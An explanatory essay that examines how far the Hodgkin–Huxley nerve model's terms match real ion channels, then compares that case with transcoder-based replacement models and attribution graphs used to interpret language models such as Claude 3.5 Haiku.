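| Time after the step | Proportion open (n⁴) | Average number open | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 102 | 9.9% |
| 2 ms | 0.177 | 1,774 | 2.2% |
| much later | 0.544 | 5,445 | 0.9% |

Each gate jumps between open and closed, and the S-shaped curve that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted describes how many gates are open. That number fluctuates most, relative to its average, when the neuron is at rest, because so few gates are open then.

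A squid axon has far more than 10,000 gates. *Analysis of sodium current fluctuations in the cut-open squid giant axon* (1984) gives the conductance of one open sodium channel as 3.5 picosiemens (trillionths of a siemens). The 1952 model has a maximum sodium conductance of 120 mS/cm², which would take about 340 million such channels per square millimetre. When 17 per cent of them are open, as at the peak in the 50-millivolt example, the conductance of one square millimetre fluctuates by about 0.01 per cent, which Hodgkin and Huxley had no realistic chance of seeing in their records.

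### The recordings of 1980

In the late 1970s physiologists developed the patch clamp, a technique for recording the current through a single channel. Levy reproduces records from sodium channels in cultured rat muscle cells, which Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published in 1980. The current through a channel switched on and off abruptly at unpredictable times, but the sum of several hundred such currents looked much like the smooth current across a whole cell. Sigworth and Neher themselves related these results to the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

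Levy stresses that these recordings did not depend on knowing the channels' structure. They confirmed the discrete gating picture before biologists had made much progress on that structure. If the 1952 model had been a sketch of the kind Craver describes, completing it should have required structural research. On Levy's account, the model needed only confirmation that the gates exist and behave as the picture requires, and structural studies were neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

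The random steps are also detectable in a larger population of channels. For *The variance of sodium current fluctuations at the node of Ranvier*, Sigworth (1980) blocked the potassium currents in frog nerve fibres and applied the same 20-millisecond depolarisation between 80 and 512 times. The current varied by about 1 per cent from one record to the next. If all this variation came from the gates, and half of them were open, the formula above would give about 10,000 gates. Both assumptions are rough, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

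The 1952 equations have no term for the fluctuations, so measuring them provides information that the equations don't. A membrane with 10,000 gates has the same maximum conductance as one with 100 gates that each conduct a hundred times as well. The same Hodgkin–Huxley equations therefore describe both, but the second membrane is ten times as noisy. The equations could also describe a membrane with no gates, whose conductance changed smoothly everywhere.

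This is a problem for Levy. The equations contain neither N nor the conductance of a single gate, so they explain how gates add up only when combined with the discrete gating picture. If that picture came from later physiologists, part of the achievement Levy describes was theirs.

### Did Hodgkin and Huxley have gates in mind?

Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out the discrete gating picture systematically, but he thinks they held it tentatively. Their wording supports him, because in their physical picture for sodium the conductance is proportional to "the number of sites" where the particles are in the right positions, which amounts to counting open gates. They also assumed that each particle is on one side of the membrane or the other when they estimated the charge that moves.

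Hodgkin and Huxley's evidence for the picture was weaker. Levy cites two findings, of which the first is the failure of the carrier mechanism. He writes that Hodgkin and Huxley could rule this mechanism out, but they rejected only one version of it.

Levy also finds that temperature affects how fast the conductance rises but not its maximum. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952) compared two axons from the same squid, one at 6 °C and the other at 22 °C. The currents in the warmer axon changed about six times as fast. Its outward current was about 1.5 times as large, and its inward current during a 50-millivolt depolarisation was roughly the same size. So temperature did affect the size of the currents, but much less than their speed.

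This is what one would expect of gates, since warming makes them open sooner but does not add any, and ions probably move through an open gate a little faster. However, gates that could open partway would behave the same way. Levy acknowledges that the temperature results do not rule out some alternatives.

The parts of the picture had quite different support in 1952:

| Part of the picture | Evidence in 1952 |
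|---|---|
| Voltage controls the gates | Strong: at a fixed voltage the sodium current kept the same time course whether it flowed inwards or outwards, so the current itself was not in control |
| Each gate admits one kind of ion | Incomplete: a single system that switched from sodium to potassium remained possible, although the potassium conductance rose too slowly for a direct switch |
| A gate is fully open or closed | None from single gates; the smooth records fit partly open gates equally well |
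| Gates act independently of one another | None; this was an assumption |

The 1952 paper already contained the discrete gating picture, but most of the evidence for it came later. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the physical interpretation of their equations was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". In Craver's terms, the discrete gating picture was a how-possibly model in 1952, although it claimed much less than the account of three activating particles and one inactivating particle, and so could be wrong in fewer ways.

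Hodgkin and Huxley had set out to find the molecular detail, which makes it harder to show that they left it out deliberately. Levy replies that the model they produced had a different aim from their original one. Their 1952 paper partly supports this. They thought their experiments unlikely to yield "any certain information" about the molecular events behind the permeability changes, which explains only why the detail was unavailable. But their claim to have a sufficient explanation suggests that they thought the impulse could be explained without it. The model would then be an abstraction when used to explain the impulse, and a sketch when used to explain the permeability changes.

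### Does more detail make a better explanation?

Levy offers two reasons why mechanists overlooked this kind of abstraction. First, they tend to think of machines, and illustrate their theory with clocks, mousetraps and vending machines. Each part of a clock has its own place and job, so an account that skips a part is missing something, but ten thousand gates that all do the same job do not each need a description. Levy calls the axon a mixed case, because the channel proteins resemble small machines but the flow of ions through many of them does not. Second, mechanists developed their view in opposition to the covering-law theory, and in rejecting its emphasis on deduction they also came to neglect mathematical reasoning.

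According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, which accompany an encyclopedia entry, Craver denies being committed to the claim that more details are always better. He points out that scientists often have legitimate practical reasons for omitting them.

Craver and Kaplan have since made this answer more precise by arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast someone wants to explain, meaning why one thing happened instead of a specified alternative. For example, the number of gates and their independence are relevant to why the axon's total conductance is smooth instead of jagged, but the shape of the protein isn't. The charged parts of the protein are relevant to why a gate opens at one voltage and stays shut at another.

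A mechanist who reasons this way can accept most of what Levy wants. The discrete gating picture explains smoothness well because it contains the details relevant to smoothness. But it is hard to say where relevance stops. The protein's structure affects p, and p affects the impulse, so the structure seems relevant to the impulse too, as do the protein's atoms. Structure becomes irrelevant only once someone takes the values of p as given. Levy separates what opens a gate from what many gates do together by taking those values as given, so the appeal to relevance relies on his distinction rather than replacing it.

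The two sides still disagree about whether leaving something out can itself make an explanation better. Craver and Kaplan think simplicity makes a model easier to use, but not more explanatory. John Connor and Charles Stevens's 1971 model of nerve cells in gastropods (the group that includes snails) is an example of how useful a simple model can be. Without needing to know the structure of any channel, they kept the form of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and added a second potassium current. With this current, the firing rate no longer jumps abruptly near threshold.

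One can also argue that the omission is explanatory. An account that includes only which gates are open, and when, implies that differently built gates with the same conductance and the same probabilities would produce the same impulse. We can therefore use it to work out what would happen if the membrane were different, and Craver himself values models that let us answer such questions. Someone who knew every detail of every channel, but did not realise that most of those details made no difference to the impulse, would have missed something about how axons work.

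### Does an abstraction give any control?

In a December 2025 preprint, Singam and Saraswat reject the abstract reading altogether. They defend an "ontic" conception of explanation, on which details explain because they let people manipulate and control particular events. They argue that the causal defences of the model, including Weber's, lead back to the mechanist position because causes matter for the same reason, but that Levy's defence does not. In their view, the model's abstract features help people build simulations, or devices that imitate natural systems, but do not let anyone control a particular action potential.

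Singam and Saraswat turn to the history of electrophysiology to decide whether such uses count as explanation. They argue that Hodgkin, Huxley and earlier researchers wanted the molecular mechanism and regarded only that as explanatory, and they conclude that the model is an incomplete explanation.

The claim about control does not apply very well to the gates. A dose of tetrodotoxin that plugs half of the sodium channels should halve ḡ_Na and leave m and h responding to voltage as before. Solving the equations then predicts whether the axon will still fire. The discrete gating picture also implies that, with half as many working gates, the sodium current at a given voltage will fluctuate about 41 per cent more relative to its size. Someone who knows that tetrodotoxin plugs channels can make both calculations without knowing how the poison fits into them.

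Their historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to have a sufficient explanation even though they lacked the molecular mechanism they wanted. Neither argument is needed to conclude that the model is incomplete, since Levy grants that the model fails to explain how the conductances change.

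## Which terms turned out to match real parts of the membrane?

Hodgkin and Huxley could not examine the physical basis of n, m and h in 1952, but later physiologists could. Most terms in the equations correspond to something in the membrane, though often not to the particles Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined. The assumption that m and h are independent was wrong.

In 1984 biologists worked out the amino-acid sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) describes the channel as one chain of more than 1,800 amino acids that folds into four similar but not identical domains, each of which crosses the membrane six times. The fourth crossing in each domain, called S4, has four to seven positive charges. Potassium channels have much the same layout, but with four separate proteins, called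 subunits, in place of the four domains. Many of the experiments below used Shaker, a fruit-fly potassium channel that can form from four identical subunits.

| Part of the 1952 model | What later work found | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane capacitance | A fatty double layer that stores about 1 microfarad per square centimetre and hardly changes during an impulse | Very good |
| Separate sodium and potassium pathways | Different proteins, which different drugs block | Very good |
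| Voltage-dependent conductance | Charged S4 segments that respond to the voltage | Very good, though the rate formulas remain fits |
| Fourth power of n | Four subunits, but each goes through several steps, and they open the pore together | Right number of parts, wrong steps |
| Third power of m | Four unlike domains, three of which move quickly | Partial |
| Independence of m from h | Inactivation depends on activation | Wrong |
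| Particles that move across the membrane | Charges that move, but as part of the channel protein and over a short distance | Right about the charge, wrong about the particles |

### Capacitance and the two pathways

The capacitance was the best-supported term in 1952 and still is. Deng (2015), in *Mechanistic Model to Replace Hodgkin-Huxley Equations*, notes that Cole's measurements fell in a narrow range around 1 microfarad per square centimetre. Cole and Curtis's 1939 recordings are the most useful test because they tracked capacitance and conductance through the same impulse. The conductance rose about fortyfold while the capacitance changed by only about 2 per cent, so whatever stores the charge stays nearly the same when the ion pathways open. Some recent models let the capacitance vary with voltage, but Drukarch and Wilhelmus (2025), in *Understanding the Scope of the Contemporary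 Controversy about the Physical Nature*, say that these models have not yet been confirmed by experiment.

Drug experiments settled whether sodium and potassium cross the membrane by separate pathways. In the 1960s Hille and others found that tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current in nerve fibres but not the potassium current, and that tetraethylammonium does the reverse. The 1952 experiments had not quite excluded a single pathway that switches from sodium to potassium, but that would make the drug results hard to explain. Protein sequences later confirmed that the two ions use different channels.

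Hodgkin and Huxley were less successful with a related assumption, that each ion crosses without being affected by the others. In 1955 Hodgkin and Richard Keynes tested it on cuttlefish axons with radioactive potassium, which let them measure the inward and outward flows separately. Hopper and Brown (2025), in *The Independence Principle*, explain what they expected. If potassium ions cross independently, then

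outward flow / inward flow = exp[(V − E_K) × F/RT]

and every 58 millivolts of driving voltage should change the ratio tenfold. Hodgkin and Keynes found that about 23 millivolts was enough. At a driving voltage of 23 millivolts, the outward flow should have been 2.5 times the inward flow, but it was about ten times as large.

Hodgkin and Keynes explained their potassium tracer results with a long, narrow pore in which ions queue in single file. An ion halfway along the pore gets through only if more ions push from behind, so the side from which ions enter more often sends across a larger share than it would if ions moved independently. They illustrated this by shaking a box of ball bearings whose two halves were joined by a narrow tube. If the tube holds three balls, a ball needs four collisions from the same side to get across. The potassium term in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describes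 only the net current, so the tracer results don't invalidate it. But they gave physiologists a reason to think of potassium pathways as pores long before anyone had isolated a channel.

### The charge that moves

Hodgkin and Huxley had failed to detect the small current, now called the gating current, that moving charges in the membrane should produce. Armstrong and Bezanilla recorded it in the squid axon in 1973, a few months after Schneider and Chandler reported a similar current in frog muscle.

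The gating current was hard to measure because two larger currents flow at the same time. *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023) describes how Armstrong and Bezanilla removed them. They eliminated the sodium current by replacing sodium with ions that cannot pass through the channel and by adding tetrodotoxin. To remove the current that charges the membrane, they added the responses to equal positive and negative voltage steps. The charging currents cancelled because an ordinary capacitor draws equal and opposite currents for such steps. The gating current did not cancel, because at a very negative voltage the gating charges are already as far in as they go, and a further negative step hardly moves them.

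A brief outward current remained, mostly over before the sodium current had properly started. It was about 2 per cent of the largest sodium current, small enough for Hodgkin and Huxley to have missed. They were therefore right to argue, from the steepness of the sodium conductance, that something with a large charge must move in the membrane.

The gating and sodium currents did not decay at the relative rates the equations implied. In the model, when the voltage returns to rest after a short depolarisation, m decays with some time constant τ. The gating current depends on how fast m changes, so it decays as exp(−t/τ). The sodium conductance depends on m³, so it and the sodium current should decay as exp(−3t/τ), three times as fast. In the experiments, the sodium current rarely decayed more than 1.2 times as fast as the gating current, so the three particles cannot be returning independently.

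The 1984 sequence suggested what the moving charges were, and biologists tested the idea by changing individual amino acids. When Stühmer, Conti and colleagues removed positive charges from the S4 of the sodium channel's first domain, the channel became less sensitive to voltage. In a more exact experiment on Shaker, Aggarwal and MacKinnon measured the total charge that moved and divided it by the number of channels, which they counted with a radioactive toxin. A normal channel moved 13.6 elementary charges. Neutralising any one of the first four charges on S4 reduced this by about 4, as expected if each of four subunits had lost one charge that normally crosses the whole voltage difference. Bezanilla's laboratory found reductions of 5 to 7, more than the loss of four charges can explain, and concluded that the mutations also had side effects.

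Hodgkin and Huxley estimated about 6 charges for sodium and 4.5 for potassium. They called these minimum values because their calculation assumed that the charge moves in a single step. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini give 12 to 16, from later measurements that allow for several steps.

Other experiments showed where the charges go. Biologists replaced charged amino acids in S4 with cysteine, which reacts with certain chemicals, and then applied those chemicals to one side of the membrane at a time. Some positions were exposed to the inside of the cell at rest and to the outside after a depolarisation. Water-filled hollows in the protein reach in from both sides of the membrane, so the charges cross only the narrow plug between them, which is 5 to 10 ångströms thick. Almost all of the voltage falls across this plug.

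The direction of movement also differs. Engelbrecht, Tamm and Peets (2026), in *On phenomenology of physical effects in axons*, quote the 1952 passage in which m is the proportion of activating molecules "on the inside of the membrane". Depolarisation makes m rise, so these molecules would have to be negatively charged and move inwards. The real S4 segments are positive and move outwards. Later reviews usually credit Hodgkin and Huxley with positive particles that move outwards, which makes their picture look closer to the modern one than it was. No clamp record could have distinguished the two versions, because a negative charge moving in and a positive charge moving out produce the same current and respond to voltage in the same way.

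### Inactivation depends on activation

In the equations, h responds to voltage regardless of m. In 1977 Armstrong and Bezanilla tested this by comparing how much gating charge moved out during a depolarisation with how much came back afterwards. If the charges simply move out and back, the two amounts should always be equal.

After depolarisations shorter than about a millisecond, all the gating charge returned promptly. Less did so after longer ones, and only a third after those beyond about 10 milliseconds. This loss developed and wore off at the same rates as inactivation. When Armstrong and Bezanilla removed inactivation with pronase, an enzyme they had already used for this in 1973, most of the missing charge came back. The inactivated channel had evidently been holding the gating charges in place.

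So inactivation appears to depend on voltage only because it is coupled to activation, which does depend on voltage. It has no voltage sensor of its own. Armstrong and Bezanilla proposed a "ball and chain" mechanism, in which a loose piece of the channel protein swings into the open pore and plugs it. The piece can't fit until activation has made room for it.

Hoshi, Zagotta and Aldrich found such a piece in the Shaker potassium channel in 1990. Unlike the squid's potassium conductance in the 1952 model, Shaker inactivates quickly. When they deleted amino acids from the protein's N-terminal end, the channel still opened but no longer inactivated quickly. According to Catacuzzeno and colleagues, removing this end also stopped the gating charge from getting stuck. The result supports the ball-and-chain idea directly for Shaker, but only by analogy for the squid's sodium channel, where a loop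 between the third and fourth domains has a similar function. However, Heinemann and colleagues found stuck charge in modified Shaker channels that did not inactivate, so the two do not always occur together.

Of all the terms in the model, h, the inactivation variable, is the clearest example of one that works well but misdescribes its cause. It gives roughly the right fraction of available channels at each voltage, which is almost all that the model needs to reproduce the impulse. But the equations don't indicate that inactivation affects the charges that open the channel.

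### The fourth power and the third

Hodgkin and Huxley knew that the fourth power made the potassium conductance rise slightly too early. In 1960, Cole and John Moore showed that the mismatch could be much larger. They held a squid axon at very negative voltages, down to about −210 millivolts, before depolarising it. The potassium current then kept its shape but started later than the 1952 equations allow.

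The equations do predict some extra delay, and it is possible to calculate how much. A long negative period lowers n, so n has further to climb. But n is a proportion and can't fall below zero. In the earlier example of a 50-millivolt depolarisation, n starts from 0.318 and heads for 0.859 with a time constant of 2.1 milliseconds. If it starts from zero instead, it needs

2.1 × ln[0.859/(0.859 − 0.318)] ≈ 1.0 millisecond

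to reach 0.318, and from then on it follows the same curve. No preceding voltage, however negative, can delay the current by more than this one millisecond.

Cole and Moore needed about the twenty-fifth power of n to fit their records. If n starts from zero, the fourth power reaches 1 per cent of its final value after 0.4 time constants, and the twenty-fifth power only after 1.8. Nobody concluded that the channel has twenty-five particles. The likely explanation is that each S4 segment moves through several positions in turn. At the resting voltage some segments are already partway along, while a very negative voltage pushes them all back to the start.

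Shaker's gating currents are also consistent with each segment moving in more than one step. If each segment moved in a single step, the gating current would be largest at the start, but it takes a moment to rise, more noticeably after a very negative voltage. Physiologists disagreed for years about a similar rise in the gating current of squid sodium channels. Bezanilla and colleagues eventually attributed the rise they had seen to uneven charging of the axon's membrane, but other laboratories still found one after correcting for this.

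The third power of m is harder to judge, because a sodium channel has four domains. Researchers attached a fluorescent label to the S4 segment of each domain in turn and tracked its movement by changes in brightness. S4 moved quickly in the first three domains and more slowly in the fourth. The current began to rise before the fourth S4 had visibly moved, and the fourth domain seems to matter mainly for inactivation. This pattern resembles m³h, except that in the real channel the slow segment is not independent of the other three.

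### Models with many states

Physiologists now often use Markov models, which list the states a channel can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The rates may depend on the voltage, but not on how the channel reached its present state. To get the current, one calculates the fraction of channels in an open state.

The 1952 equations are a special case of this, as *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models* explains. For potassium, the states are the number of particles in position, from 0 to 4, and only the last one conducts:

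| Step | Forward rate | Backward rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4α | β |
| 1 to 2 | 3α | 2β |
| 2 to 3 | 2α | 3β |
| 3 to 4 (open) | α | 4β |

The first forward rate is 4α because any of the four particles can move into position, and the last backward rate is 4β because any of the four can leave. If the particles start out independent, the fraction of channels in the open state is exactly n⁴. Independence means that α and β alone determine all eight rates. A more general Markov model drops this assumption and lets each step have its own rates.

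*Computational modeling of cardiac electrophysiology and arrhythmogenesis* describes a simplified sodium channel with one activation gate and one inactivation gate. Each gate can be open or closed, so the channel has four states. In the Hodgkin–Huxley form, the channel has to inactivate at the same rate whether its activation gate is open or closed. A Markov model can make inactivation fast for open channels and slow for closed ones, so that inactivation follows activation. It can also represent a drug that binds only to open channels, which has no natural place in a model built from n, m and h.

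This freedom lets Markov models fit the results that contradict the 1952 form. Extra closed states give a longer delay after a very negative voltage. When successive steps in a chain share one forward rate and one backward rate, the sodium current decays about 1.2 times as fast as the gating current, instead of three times as fast. If the gating charges can't return from an inactivated state, some of the charge gets stuck.

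A better fit doesn't mean that every state is real, however. The sodium model with the correct decay implies that 6.8 charges move per channel, about half the measured number, and Catacuzzeno and colleagues say the reason is unclear. For Shaker, physiologists in the 1990s could choose between two kinds of model. In one, the four subunits moved independently through two steps each and then opened the pore together. In the other, the whole channel went through eight states in a row. The second reproduced several features of the gating current better. But when crystal structures showed the four voltage sensors far apart at the edges of the channel, most researchers came to prefer models with independent subunits, a preference they would not have reached from the fit to the currents or the number of states.

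### Where the two forms agree

Markov models take longer to run and have more constants to estimate than Hodgkin–Huxley models, so it matters whether the simpler form is good enough. In *Comparison between Hodgkin–Huxley and Markov formulations of cardiac ion channels*, Carbonell-Pascual, Godoy and colleagues (2016) rewrote four Markov models in the Hodgkin–Huxley form. The models covered a potassium current and a sodium current in heart cells, each with a normal channel and a mutant linked to an inherited disorder of heart rhythm. The researchers then ran both forms in a simulated heart cell.

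The two forms produced similar currents (correlations above 0.92) and almost identical action potentials (correlations above 0.99). The duration of the action potentials also changed with heart rate in much the same way. Carbonell-Pascual and colleagues concluded that the simpler form may be adequate for simulating how such mutations affect the action potential.

This is good evidence that the impulse is not very sensitive to how a modeller divides a channel into states. It is weaker evidence about mutations, because Carbonell-Pascual and colleagues gave each mutant channel its own Hodgkin–Huxley version instead of predicting its behaviour from the normal one. Correlation also misses differences in size, since two curves of the same shape but different heights are perfectly correlated. And they compared two models with each other, not a model with a living cell.

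The two forms behave differently when something changes one part of the gating and not the rest. *Acute Effects of Sex Steroid Hormones on Susceptibility to Cardiac Arrhythmias* simulates guinea-pig heart cells in which the hormone oestradiol shifts the voltage at which a potassium channel activates. In the Hodgkin–Huxley form, a modeller can shift activation without changing inactivation, but in a coupled model the same shift also changes how many channels can inactivate. The paper uses a Markov model for this reason and notes that the difference between the two forms matters only in such cases.

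Sufficiently varied tests can reveal the difference even in a normal channel. For the human heart's sodium channel, for example, the Hodgkin–Huxley form with the usual rate formulas could closely match either the proportion of channels available at each steady voltage or the speed at which they recover from inactivation, but improving one fit made the other worse. A Markov model with five states matched both.

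### Was the fourth power luck?

Two views of the match between n⁴ and the four subunits are each right about a different part of it. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the match "a remarkable prediction", while Craver calls such matches fortuitous.

In the clamp records, the conductance rises after a delay and falls promptly, which indicates that opening the channel takes several events and closing it takes only one. This is true of the real channel, and any equations that fitted the records would have had to reflect it. But the records don't show whether the events happen to several parts or to one part that moves in stages. The potassium channel has several parts that each move in stages.

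The exponent four had much less support. Hodgkin and Huxley chose it over five or six to save work. With a working computer they might well have used six, which would not have matched the channel's four subunits. A random choice among the three exponents would have had a one in three chance of matching. Cole and Moore's twenty-fifth power confirms that the best exponent depends on the experiment as well as on the channel.

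The impulse itself provides even less information about the number. In Deng's model, each conductance is proportional to one variable, not raised to a power, and the model still produces all-or-nothing impulses, a refractory period and an impulse after a long negative current. Deng also fitted it to an impulse that Hodgkin and Huxley had recorded.

The sodium match also calls for caution because people chose it after they had learned about the channel's domains. Reviewers now connect the third power of m with the three fast domains, but if Hodgkin and Huxley had used m⁴, reviewers could have connected it just as easily with all four.

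More recent attempts to count from electrical records have met the same difficulty. The gating current is slightly noisy because it consists of many small jumps of charge, and the size of the jumps can be estimated from the size of the noise. Conti and Stühmer estimated 2.3 elementary charges per jump for sodium channels, and Bezanilla's laboratory later got 2.4 for Shaker. Structural evidence suggests that the charges cross one at a time, which would make each jump about 1 charge. Catacuzzeno and colleagues simulated a voltage sensor in which four charges crossed separately, then filtered the simulated current as a real amplifier would. The estimate from the noise was 2.1 charges per jump, because filtering had merged crossings that happened in quick succession. With less filtering, the estimate moved towards 1.

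Craver's word "fortuitous" therefore fits the exponent quite well, though not the moving charge.

### Heat, swelling and the soliton

The equations do not describe everything that happens in a nerve fibre during an impulse. The fibre gives off a little heat and then reabsorbs most of it, and its width, length and internal pressure change slightly. In 1964 Hodgkin called the reabsorption of heat perhaps the "most puzzling observation", since currents through a resistance should only warm it.

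Thomas Heimburg and Andrew Jackson proposed a different account in 2005. In their model, the impulse is a soliton, a wave that travels without changing shape, which compresses the membrane's fatty layer as it passes. The layer briefly changes from a fluid to a more ordered state and back, somewhat like freezing and melting. This releases and then reabsorbs heat, thickens the membrane and alters its voltage. In this model, the wave causes the voltage change and does not depend on ions flowing through channels.

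Most physiologists reject this account. One objection is that two impulses that meet head-on in an axon cancel each other, whereas solitons should pass through each other. Drukarch and Wilhelmus, who are sympathetic to the model, answer that pulses can cancel in a version with additional terms. They concede that the original model was only qualitative, whereas the Hodgkin–Huxley model was quantitative, and that it needs far more work before anyone could call it the better explanation. They would like researchers to develop both models as separate perspectives. The experiments on channels are a bigger obstacle than Drukarch and Wilhelmus allow. A soliton theory would have to explain why a toxin that plugs one kind of protein abolishes the impulse, and why removing charges from that protein changes its response to voltage.

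The heat and swelling are real whether or not the soliton exists. Engelbrecht and colleagues keep the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and assume that the electrical signal causes the other effects. To model the heat, they add a variable that represents chemical reactions that may release and absorb heat. Its equation is much like those for n, m and h. Their model reproduces the pattern of warming and cooling that A. V. Hill's group measured in 1958, but they chose its constants to fit those measurements, so the agreement does not show that the reactions occur.

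## How does a replacement model stand in for a neural network?

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to clamp records from a small number of axons. Researchers building a replacement model can record the exact input and output of every layer of a neural network, for billions of words of text, and can repeat any experiment as often as they like. But many different sets of parts could still reproduce the same outputs, so they face a choice like Hodgkin and Huxley's choice of n⁴. They pick a kind of part that people can interpret.

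### The layer to imitate

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately.

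An MLP layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The layer then adds up the results. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

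### The transcoder

A transcoder imitates one MLP layer with a much larger number of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the standard form. An encoder takes the layer's input x and computes how active each feature is:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_enc and b_enc are numbers set in training. A decoder then turns the active features into an imitation of the layer's output:

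TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature therefore has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the output. Training adjusts both to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The first term is the squared difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this. Neither term compares how the layer and the transcoder compute their outputs, so a transcoder that reached the right output by quite different steps would have just as low a loss.

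To check whether people could interpret the features, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random features from one transcoder. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the features. These patterns show when a feature is active, but not whether the original layer contains anything that corresponds to it.

### The cross-layer version

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published a method based on a cross-layer transcoder. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature in this version reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ's output is then a sum over all the layers up to ℓ:

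ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W_dec(1→ℓ) holds the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. The loss sums the squared errors of all layers and again includes a penalty for activity.

The cross-layer version gives shorter explanations. Networks often strengthen the same piece of information in successive layers, and separate transcoders represent this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the underlying network, which makes it more likely that the two work differently.

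### Replacing every layer at once

The full replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP layer's output and runs the attention layers as usual. This is a hard test of the transcoder because each error changes the input to the next layer, so the transcoder has to handle inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Errors could build up in the same way when Hodgkin and Huxley calculated a nerve impulse with the voltage free to change, but the impulse speed they calculated was only about 11 per cent too low.

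The full replacement model does less well. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small 18-layer research network, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the network in 50 per cent of cases. The researchers excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the network predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

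### Why the local version always agrees

For a closer match, researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens. They also record the numbers by which the network divides the residual stream to keep its size under control (normalisation). The local model reuses these recorded values instead of calculating its own. Finally, at every layer and token, they add back the transcoder's error, which is the difference between the MLP layer's true output y and the imitation ŷ:

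ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The first layer's output is now exactly right, so the second layer receives the right input, and so on up to the prediction. This would work with any transcoder, even one with random weights. An invented layer whose output is a single number shows why:

| | Good transcoder | Bad transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| True output on the prompt | 10 | 10 |
| Transcoder's output | 9 | −40 |
| Error added back | 1 | 50 |
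| Local model's output | 10 | 10 |
| True output after a change to the input | 14 | 14 |
| Transcoder's output after the change | 12.5 | −41 |
| Local model's output, with the same error added | 13.5 | 9 |

On the original prompt, both local models reproduce the network's output exactly. They differ only when the input changes, because the error term stays fixed while the transcoder responds to the new input. Similarly, if Hodgkin and Huxley had added the difference between the calculated and recorded impulses to their calculation, they would have matched the recording exactly but learned nothing about the membrane.

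Ameisen and colleagues likewise write that an exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which becomes less accurate farther from that point. The local model is still useful because it divides the network's activity on the prompt into a part the features account for and a part labelled as error.

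### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the parts of a local replacement model influence one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node adds directly to another, calculated as the first node's activation times the strength of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input.

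The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, up to the threshold at which the feature becomes active. The inputs add this way because the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement model explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that least influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

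### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the network correctly completes with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

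Lindsey and colleagues built a graph from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and sorted the active features into groups. One group was active on Dallas, another on Texas, and another on the word "capital". Other groups promoted outputs, either the name of a capital ("say a capital") or "Austin" specifically ("say Austin"). In the graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, the "capital" group activates the "say a capital" group, and both routes lead to "say Austin". They concluded that the network reasons in two steps here but also uses a shortcut.

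The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To suppress a group of features, they set each one to a negative multiple of its normal activation, calculated the resulting decoder output, and put this into the network's MLP outputs over a range of layers. The later layers ran normally, except that this method keeps attention patterns fixed.

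| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall; "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall; "Texas" hardly changes | |
| Suppress "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

The California features in the last test came from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. Swapping in features for places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

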